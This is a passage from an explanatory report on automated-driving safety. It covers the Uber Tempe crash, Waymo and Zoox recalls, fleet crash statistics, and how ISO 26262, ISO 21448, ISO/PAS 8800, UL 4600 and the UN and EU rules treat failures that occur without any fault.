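Uber's rules for emergencies limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph (71 km/h), so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before it would reach her. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away, based on its recorded speeds.

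At that point, Uber's design called for a one-second pause for the system to check for a false alarm or the operator to take over. If a collision was still unavoidable within the braking limits, the system would sound an alert and slow down gently. The system followed this design, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped in about 21 metres if full braking had begun at once. The car could therefore brake much harder than the specification allowed.

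The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A system's report on itself is limited evidence, but the recorded behaviour also closely matches the design, so there was probably no fault. The rules on tracking history, crossing pedestrians and emergency braking were insufficiencies of specification, and the changing labels were a performance insufficiency.

The specification probably mattered more. If the software had kept the tracking history, it could have measured her movement across the road even while the labels changed. Uber made that change after the crash. It told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber revised the software knowing what had happened, so this result does not show how the new version would handle another situation Uber had not anticipated.

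The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. This is compatible with the classification above, since Uber relied on the operator to compensate for the known weaknesses of an experimental system. She was also the last safeguard after Uber had removed others. Less than five months earlier, according to Fortune, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars to one operator. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. None of these decisions was a malfunction as ISO 26262 defines the term.

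### What a US recall report contains

For fleets without operators, the most useful public documents are often recall reports. A company files one with NHTSA when it decides that its product has a safety defect. US law defines "defect" to include defects in performance as well as in construction, components and materials. A car that works as designed but performs dangerously can therefore be defective in the same legal sense as a car with a broken part.

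Waymo left the form's cause field blank in its 2026 reports on flooded roads and construction zones, and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, did the same in its report on heavy smoke. Most of the evidence is in the description of the defect and the chronology.

All three reports estimate that 100% of the recalled systems have the defect. This rules out a random hardware fault but not an ordinary software bug, which every copy shares. A units error in the planning code and a missing rule about floods would both produce that figure.

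Waymo selected the recalled vehicles by their software and by what they could do without a driver. The construction-zone recall therefore included all 3,871 cars that could have made the mistake, though far fewer did.

NHTSA filed that recall under electrical systems, in a subcategory for self-driving software. Its letter acknowledging the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), uses almost the same category. Counting recalls by these categories would place both with electrical problems, whatever their cause. The cases here are a selection, so the proportion that look like functional insufficiencies does not indicate how common they are among all recalls of automated cars.

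### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

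This case differs from the kangaroo because the car detected the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water "on higher speed roadways", which suggests that the car's response depended on the type of road. A designer might have chosen this because a car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind. If the engineers specified slowing down as the right response, the specification was wrong.

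Two other explanations are consistent with the report. A camera or lidar normally measures the surface of the water and not its depth, so the car may have been unable to distinguish a deep flood from a shallow one, which would be a performance insufficiency. Or the specification may have required the car to stop and a programming error prevented it, which would be a systematic fault. An insufficiency of specification is the most likely explanation, but only Waymo can check it against the written requirements.

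On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction would reduce the risk whether the cause was a bad rule, a sensor limit or a bug, so it does not help identify the cause. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

The April restriction may not have gone far enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These may have been slower streets that the restriction did not cover.

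### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recall began with a larger group of incidents. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed six in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo also referred to events beyond these 13 without giving a number.

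Waymo said the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Failing to recognise a zone could be a performance insufficiency, or an insufficiency of specification if nobody had listed that kind of closure. The wrong priority looks more like an insufficiency of specification. For example, a car might move between two cones to avoid a vehicle drifting towards it, because its planner treats the cones as the smaller danger. A learned planner could also acquire such a preference from its training data without an engineer specifying it. The report does not break down the 13 incidents by reason.

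Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more use of remote assistance. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that Waymo counted eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. Separately, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, a day after three cars had entered a construction zone, according to the California Department of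 Motor Vehicles' account in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". It said the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The ban also covered driverless testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles.

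Recurrence after a software update is evidence of an insufficiency, though not proof. Closures combine signs, cones, patrol cars and work vehicles in many ways, so an update trained or tested on the spring incidents could still miss the autumn ones. The autumn incidents count as a new kind of failure under the rule Li and colleagues proposed for counting failures, because the existing fix did not prevent them. But a poorly tested bug fix can also fail, and the public documents do not give the reason this update failed.

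Waymo's restrictions also had a weakness, because road crews can close a lane before any map shows it. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo changed where its cars could operate on 6 November to keep them away from closed lanes, but the next three incidents occurred three days later. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways, a restriction it can enforce with a map.

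### Zoox and the heavy smoke

The smoke recall is the smallest of these cases and is based on one incident. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi entered a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with remote guidance. Zoox described the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles.

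Zoox wrote that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, and that the update "enhances existing capability". If the cars already had some ability to detect smoke, the specification probably mentioned it. That points to a performance insufficiency, with the heavy smoke and the missing cones together as the triggering condition. But a specification can mention smoke and still be insufficient. For instance, it might require the car to detect smoke drifting across a lane but not mention a fire engine hidden behind it.

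The report covers software that Zoox released and installed on its driverless cars from 23 April 2026 onwards. That date might point to a bug, because the April release could have introduced an error if earlier software had handled heavy smoke correctly. The date could also mark only when these cars began using that software on public roads, without any change in how they handled smoke.

Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. One event gives only a rough idea of the rate. Under the assumptions behind the 3/*n* rule, the 95% interval for the average number of events over that much driving runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Smoke scenes may therefore be a minor problem for Zoox, or the company may have been lucky to encounter only one.

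### A police officer out of sight

Waymo's second November recall concerns how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. In May 2026, a Waymo car recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped. Vehicles crossing the junction then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong reported that Waymo found its system did not reliably retain a command while the person who had given it was out of sight.

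Once the lorry hid the officer, the car only had to remember the signal it had already detected. The specification may have required the car to obey a visible officer but not covered what to do when the officer disappeared from view, in which case the collision could have happened without any fault. Or the program may have failed to store the command as intended, which would be a fault. This is another case where outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Either way, the collision closely resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software also lost information that its sensors had already collected.

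Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the problem. It completed the software update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Collisions with animals

In the best-known recent collision between a driverless car and an animal, a Waymo car killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco's Mission District in October 2025. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as the vehicle pulled away. The following month, another Waymo car in the city hit a small dog that was off its lead.

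Neither case is a good match for the kangaroo. Detectors for city streets are very probably trained on cats and dogs, so the software had probably learned about both species. The cat may have been hard to detect because it was under the car, where sensors on the roof and sides have trouble seeing. That would be a performance insufficiency. But if the car detected the cat beside the kerb, perhaps its software should have waited until the cat reappeared. That would concern the specification, as with the hidden police officer. A collision with the dog could happen even with perfect detection and braking, if the dog ran out within the car's stopping distance.

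To classify a collision with an animal, an investigator needs the sensor recording, the labels the software gave the animal, and the time braking began. The NTSB obtained the equivalent evidence for the Tempe crash, but investigators seldom publish that much detail about collisions with animals.

### Two recalls that look more like faults

In January 2025, Tesla recalled about 239,000 cars because a circuit board in the car's computer could short out, leaving the driver without the reversing camera's picture. The cars had driver-assistance features but were not automated. This was a fault rather than a functional insufficiency, because the specification includes a working board and a shorted one departs from it.

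Tesla changed the software that controls how the computer powers up, and replaced boards that had failed or come under damaging stress. A software remedy does not imply a software problem, so someone who read only this part of the record could misclassify even this failure.

A software fault is harder to identify from outside. The best candidate is the failure behind Waymo's December 2025 recall, in which its cars passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, one car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the recall to software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. This range suggests that the August release broke something that had worked before, which would make the failure a software fault.

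Later incidents make that explanation less convincing. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Either the November release did not remove the bug, or the cars also had trouble with school buses for another reason.

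Waymo could probably find out whether the August release caused the problem by replaying its recordings of school buses through older software. If the version from before 20 August stops where the August version drives on, the release introduced a fault. If both versions drive on, the problem is older than the release and could be an insufficiency. An assessor with access to the company can ask for this test without first agreeing with it on terminology.

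### Comparing the whole fleet with human drivers

None of these cases shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo claims, based on its own calculations, that its cars are safer. By December 2025 it was reporting 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer with serious injuries, and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR. Rivers cites Waymo's latest figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. An independent analysis by the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

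Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano also published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They estimated 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers on comparable roads, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious injuries are rare, but even its lower end represents fewer crashes than for human drivers.

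The exact percentages are open to question. The researchers worked for the company whose cars they assessed. Human drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report most of theirs, so a fair comparison must estimate the missing human crashes. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Correcting for these problems could change the size of the difference considerably, but would probably not reverse it for injuries in general.

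Showing a low death rate takes far more mileage. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The 56.7 million miles in the paper are less than a quarter of that.

The mileage must also include the conditions in question. Waymo opened its freeway service in 2025, and the paper's data end in January of that year, so the results provide little evidence about closed freeway lanes. Later crash statistics may not provide much either, because they exclude the 11 incidents in October and November, which involved no collisions. The California regulator still considered those incidents dangerous enough to stop the service. Crash statistics also exclude cases where a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

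A fleet can therefore have an unresolved insufficiency and still crash less often than human drivers. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would seriously injure 100 people, including 2 road workers, and a robotaxi fleet seriously injures 9, including 4 road workers. The fleet causes 91% fewer serious injuries overall but is twice as dangerous for road workers. Driving more miles would make both figures more precise, but it would not make the fleet any safer in closed lanes.

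## Judging a safety case: what newer standards and laws require

Suppose the invented company gives an outside assessor the safety case for its Level 4 car. The top claim is that the car "is acceptably safe in accordance with ISO 26262". The company supports this claim with an ASIL D rating for the camera computer, a single-point fault metric of 99.2% and a long record of passed tests. Even if every figure is correct, the car would still drive into a kangaroo. The assessor has to find out whether anyone looked for failures of that kind.

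### Nine questions for an assessor

The order of the questions matters. Test results, for example, mean little until the company has established what the car is supposed to detect.

| | Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What exactly does the company claim? | A definition of "safe", and a claim about the whole car on its intended roads | The top claim is conformity with ISO 26262 |
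| 2 | What must the car handle, and who checked the list? | Item definition and ODD, compared with outside sources such as wildlife records | The list comes from another country, or shrank after a failed test |
| 3 | What can go wrong when nothing is broken? | An analysis linking triggering conditions to hazardous events | Every cause is a failed part or a bug |
| 4 | How much risk is acceptable, and what does that demand of each detector? | An acceptance criterion with reasons, and a calculation from it to error rates | An ASIL or a hardware failure rate takes the place of a detection target |
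| 5 | Does the detector achieve this? | Misses and false alarms at the same threshold, counted over separate encounters | One accuracy figure per picture |
| 6 | What could testing have missed? | An upper bound from mileage, and the number of kinds of event that occurred only once | A statement that no unknown hazards remain |
| 7 | How does the car recognise its own limits? | Tests in which conditions leave the ODD without warning | A promise that the car will only drive inside its ODD |
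| 8 | Who bears the remaining risk? | Separate results for groups such as road workers and emergency crews | Only a comparison with the average driver |
| 9 | What would make the company withdraw its claim after release? | Indicators with thresholds, and someone with the power to stop the fleet | A monitoring plan without thresholds |

The invented safety case fails the first question because its top claim covers only malfunctions. The assessor can then ask for the company's recommendation for release. Clause 12 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) includes this recommendation in the evaluation of whether a company has achieved SOTIF. A company that applied the standard should be able to produce it within a day.

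Citing an ASIL as proof that perception is good enough is probably the clearest warning sign in a safety case. If the company writes that its camera system "detects obstacles to ASIL D", the assessor should ask how many encounters with obstacles support the statement. The company may answer with the hardware failure target of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show that rate for missed obstacles by the 3/*n* rule, it would need 300 million hours of driving without a miss, which would take a hundred test cars, each driving ten hours a day, more than 800 years.

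For the second question, the assessor should ask for the revision history of the item definition as well as the current version. The history will show whether, for example, "large animals" was changed to "moose, deer and cattle" a week before the detector passed its tests.

The third question invites a long list of triggering conditions, which an assessor can easily mistake for a complete one. A spot check is a better test of coverage. The assessor could spend a morning with a road crew in New South Wales, write down ten conditions that worry the crew, and look for each one in the company's analysis. Two missing conditions would be reason enough to send the analysis back. Even if all ten are there, the analysis could still lack up to 26% of such conditions at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. That calculation treats the ten as a random sample, which they are not, but the check takes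 little time and does not rely on the company to think of the conditions.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI components

A company whose detector is a learned model may also cite ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. According to its introduction, ISO (2024) handles malfunctions of an AI system by adapting or extending clauses of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. It therefore keeps the division between the two standards and adds guidance for both kinds of problem.

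ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance and does not need to sense the road. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, and considers it sufficient alongside ISO 26262 because the system has no complex sensors. A learned estimator can be badly wrong without any fault, perhaps in a colder winter than its training data included. ISO 26262 excludes such errors, and ISO 21448 was not meant for systems without complex sensors.

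For perception, the most useful additions concern data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has a clause that treats a dataset much like a safety-related part, with its own requirements, design, verification, validation, maintenance and safety analysis. Another clause covers defining the input space, the range of inputs the model must handle. Salay and Czarnecki had proposed requirements of this sort for training data in 2018. An assessor can now ask for the input space definition and check whether it includes kangaroos. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* explains that ISO also recommends deriving safety requirements partly from insufficiencies discovered in operation, so a collision with an emu should lead to a new requirement as well as more images.

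Conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 does not imply any particular miss rate. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Each company therefore has to construct its own safety argument. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, so a company that overlooked animals in its hazard analysis could still follow ISO/PAS 8800 in every later step.

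ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Werling and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems.

The invented car shows why this step is difficult. To stay at 10⁻⁶ missed animals per hour, the car as a whole may miss up to 2% of large animals. The camera may then miss up to 4% if a lidar catches half of the animals the camera misses, or up to 20% if the lidar catches nine out of ten. The target for the camera's model depends on how often both sensors miss the same animal, and the team training the model cannot find that out by testing the model alone.

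Large language models raise further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) constructs part of a safety argument for a vehicle that uses one, with delayed steering as the hazardous event. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in the two seconds a model might take to answer. The paper finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models, and notes that a carmaker may not have access to the internals of a model it buys.

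### Whole-vehicle safety: ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

The step that Werling and colleagues found missing belongs at the level of the whole vehicle. In April 2025, ISO published a technical specification for that level, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. It gives guidance on Level 3 and Level 4 systems, from design through testing to operation on the road. It has clauses on defining risk acceptance criteria and deriving safety requirements, and one of its examples uses a quantitative criterion and a classification of incidents. This is at least an attempt at the missing step, though companies do not have to follow the example.

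ISO/TS 5083 also covers matters outside the car, including instructions to first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. An annex applies the AI guidance to automated driving. ISO exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when the document was published, so it may not apply to a particular company's car. The assessor can still use its table of contents to check for missing topics.

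UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, centres on the safety case. Koopman and Widen compare its definitions with ISO's. Koopman helped write UL 4600, so his favourable view of it is not independent, but the definitions do differ in relevant ways. UL 4600 counts any substantive adverse outcome as a loss, including damage to property and injury to animals. The dead kangaroo is therefore a loss even if the passengers are unhurt and regardless of whether the car malfunctioned.

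UL 4600 also highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item. For the invented car, adding the hardware rate of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour to the assumed 10⁻⁶ per hour for missed animals gives 1.008 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, since the hardware can fail on an empty road. But hardware contributes less than 1% of the sum, so a better monitor would barely reduce the total.

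The standard requires "safety performance indicators" and feedback from the field after release. An indicator can show that a safety case is wrong before anyone crashes. The invented company assumed one large animal in the car's path every 20,000 hours, or about 150 encounters in the fleet's first 3 million hours. If the cars record 600, the true risk is about four times the estimate, even if no car hit an animal. The count would have to come from a sensor other than the camera that misses the animals.

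The weakness of UL 4600 is its definition of "safe". A car is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. Koopman and Widen note that this gives the writers of the safety case considerable latitude. They have to argue for their definition, but a company could write a lenient one and then meet it, much as a company using ISO 26262 could write a narrow item definition. The long lists of topics in UL 4600 make omissions harder to overlook, but the safety case still needs an assessor who is willing to disagree with it.

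### The revisions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO is revising both standards, and by late 2026 neither revision had moved the boundary between them.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is at the stage where national standards bodies vote on a draft. The ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October 2026 and lasts 12 weeks, into January 2027. The ballot on Part 10, the guidelines, opened the same day. The 2018 edition is still the published one. In January 2024, UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) said not to expect the new edition before 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics the edition needed to cover.

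The scope in the draft of Part 8 is still limited to possible hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and still excludes nominal performance. Part 8 deals with supporting processes such as change management, so the new wording of Part 1, which defines a hazard, would be stronger evidence. But the parts of ISO 26262 share most of their scope text, and ISO would be unlikely to change the scope in one part and not in another. ISO has also changed the working title of Part 3 from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", but the title alone does not show whether the hazard analysis will change.

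The revision of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO started the project in October 2025 and had a working draft under study by July 2026. The draft scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and names the same two kinds of functional insufficiency, but a working draft can change a great deal before publication.

If the boundary blurs, it may blur first for AI. ISO/PAS 8800 separates insufficient outputs from systematic errors and random hardware errors. In March 2026, ISO received a proposal to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of standards, and the proposed scope in ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* refers only to "AI errors". The term could be shorthand for all three, or a first step toward combining them into a single category.

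### What the law requires

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. A company can therefore ignore ISO 21448 in many places, but it may still have a legal duty to deal with hazards that arise without a fault.

#### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a UN forum on vehicle rules, voted to adopt a regulation on automated driving systems, provisionally numbered 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the new rules the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The vote did not put the regulation into force. According to the notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object within six months. It would then enter into force on the date of its adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so a safety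 case from late 2026 cannot correctly claim approval under it.

At the same session, WP.29 dealt with a parallel Global Technical Regulation under a separate treaty that includes the United States. Countries in that treaty may incorporate the regulation into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Both texts rely on a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the texts also require a safety management system, testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release. The same source summarises draft guidance that distinguishes the car's performance in nominal, critical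 and failure situations. When a car with no faults encounters a kangaroo, the situation is nominal or critical, so the regulation applies.

The benchmark in the draft is a competent and careful human driver. This closes the loophole in ISO 26262, under which a car that ignores kangaroos behaves as intended if its specification leaves them out. A careful driver in New South Wales brakes for a kangaroo, so the car would have to as well, whatever the manufacturer specified. The benchmark is vague in harder cases, since careful drivers also hit animals that leap out at the last moment. Approval authorities will have to decide how good a competent and careful driver is.

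None of these summaries mentions an obligation to follow ISO 21448. A manufacturer could use the standard to organise its evidence or produce equivalent evidence another way.

#### The European Union and the United States

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already sets out how manufacturers obtain type approval for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it covers both functional safety and "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections. Manufacturers have to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The regulation gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/*n* rule would take 30 million hours without a death. Under the regulation, manufacturers must address the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, though the standard itself is not binding.

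US federal regulators mostly intervene after cars are in use. In 2024, Koopman and Widen described two parts to NHTSA's approach. Federal standards prescribe specific tests for specific safety features, and mainly concern conventional vehicles. NHTSA can also act on safety defects, which it usually identifies from a pattern of crashes or incidents. Neither part requires a company to follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, or to submit a safety case before its cars go on the road.

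The defect power also covers cars that work as designed. In one recall that Koopman and Widen cite, a company had programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). No part had failed, and the software did what its developers intended. Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads and closed lanes fell under the same power. But this protection usually starts after a weakness has appeared in traffic, so an assessor working before release cannot treat the absence of a recall as evidence of safety.

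### Whether SOTIF is enough

Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 21448 deals with much of what ISO 26262 leaves out, but they argue that it still falls short for driverless cars.

Koopman and Widen first criticize ISO 21448 for its assumption about completeness. The standard allows for gaps in specifications, but assumes that a company can make them complete enough before release to remove unreasonable risk. That may be impossible if there are many rare hazards. A defender of the standard can answer that it requires an acceptable remaining risk, followed by monitoring, rather than a perfect specification. Koopman and Widen grant that the standard allows for improvement after release, but object that it still assumes the risk is acceptable on the first day. They prefer UL 4600, under which a company may expect the risk to be acceptable while admitting that this expectation is quite uncertain.

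That admission could become an excuse for releasing cars with little evidence and a promise to monitor them. Whether it does depends largely on how many cars the company releases. Suppose the invented company has driven 300,000 hours without missing an animal, which supports only the claim that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that one missed animal in ten leads to an injury. If 100 cars then drive 1,000 hours each, the expected number at that upper bound is one missed animal and 0.1 injuries. For 100,000 cars, it is 1,000 missed animals and 100 injuries. A company that is honest about its uncertainty should start with the small fleet and expand it as evidence accumulates.

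The second criticism concerns the ODD. People traditionally judge a system safe for a given environment and rely on a human, such as a pilot, to keep it there. A driverless car has to keep itself there, but it may not detect that it has left the conditions it was trained for. Koopman and Widen give the example of a model whose training data included few people in yellow clothing, which might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. They therefore remove the restriction to a defined environment from their definition of a safety case.

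#### Blocked emergency crews

The third criticism is that stopping can itself cause harm. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured a person, but a car stopped in front of a fire engine delays help.

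A car that stops as designed and delays an ambulance has not malfunctioned under ISO 26262, but one could call the stop hazardous behaviour under ISO 21448, since the delay can lead to a death. Koopman and Widen reject such a generous reading as a solution. Companies that mainly want to comply have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, so a standard should be explicit. The same objection applies to engineers who would stretch "design intent" in ISO 26262 to include handling kangaroos. They may be right about the wording, but a company under pressure to release its car will read it more narrowly.

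Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is an acceptable overall risk. Another might require the car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its lights on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Such a constraint is easier to test than a fleet's effect on a city's emergency services.

One difficulty with the proposal is that stakeholders set the constraints, and the list has no obvious end. Firefighters may want a car that cannot handle a situation to clear the lane, while the cyclists beside it want it to stay where it is. Koopman and Widen also include patterns of harm, such as the 11 of the 74 San Francisco incidents that occurred around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. A vehicle engineer would struggle to write a braking requirement that addresses such a pattern. Koopman and Widen acknowledge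 that designers cannot assess every such risk in advance, and describe their definitions as the start of a discussion.

#### Keeping the two standards apart

Even if the definitions need repair, ISO has good reasons not to merge the two standards. A supplier of brake controllers can apply ISO 26262 without knowing anything about roadside wildlife, because wildlife does not affect the failure rate of its chips. The same is true of most of the electronics in a car. The battery model in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* also shows the benefit of separate documents, since its developers could leave out the one on complex sensors.

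The evidence also differs. Under a single rating, an excellent hardware result could offset, or appear to offset, a poor perception result.

Werling and colleagues, however, warn of responsibility gaps between teams. Separating the analyses also leaves nobody in charge of the whole. Both problems arise after the analyses are done, so the better remedy seems to be to keep the analyses separate and combine them in a single safety case. UL 4600 and the UN regulation both allow this. This arrangement requires one named person who has read both analyses and can explain, for instance, which team is responsible for a camera that loses contrast as it ages.

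#### Judging by overall risk

Another proposal, the positive risk balance, would make much of this dispute unnecessary. It holds that a fleet is safe enough if it injures fewer people than human drivers would on the same roads, and that it then hardly matters which standard covers the remaining crashes. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 as one consideration among several, and Koopman and Widen describe it as the main criterion in the public safety messages of Waymo and of Cruise, another robotaxi company.

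The best argument for it is that waiting also leads to injuries. Suppose human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a year of driving, and the invented fleet would injure 60. Holding back the whole fleet for a year to fix its problem with kangaroos would then result in 40 more serious injuries, so refusing every car with a known insufficiency is not a useful form of caution.

However, the company could also restrict its cars to certain roads. Suppose that kangaroos are common on a tenth of the roads, and that on those roads the fleet would injure 14 people and human drivers 10. On all the other roads, the fleet would injure 46 and human drivers 90. If the company keeps its cars off the kangaroo roads and people drive there instead, the total falls from 60 to 56. The company could not have seen this from the overall balance, which was already favourable at 60 injuries against 100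 for human drivers. With different figures the restriction could lead to more deaths, so the company has to calculate the balance separately for each type of road.

Koopman and Widen object even when the total is as low as possible. They imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Someone who counts only total deaths should accept it, but many pedestrians would not. They also argue that a car should not roll through stop signs, even if a study found that doing so prevented more rear-end collisions than it caused other crashes. They concede that constraints like these can reduce the net benefit, and possibly net safety.

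A defender of the risk balance can fairly ask how many deaths would justify dropping such a constraint. Koopman and Widen do not give a number, and their approach probably does not allow one. But existing practice is closer to their view. They note that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net benefit when deciding whether it has a defect, so a company with a good overall record can still face a recall for one dangerous behaviour.

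Before release, an assessor cannot check a positive risk balance against the actual crash rate, because the company cannot know that rate until its cars have driven a great distance on public roads. Until then, the claimed balance is a prediction based on the same estimates of missed animals and unlisted triggers that the nine questions are meant to examine.
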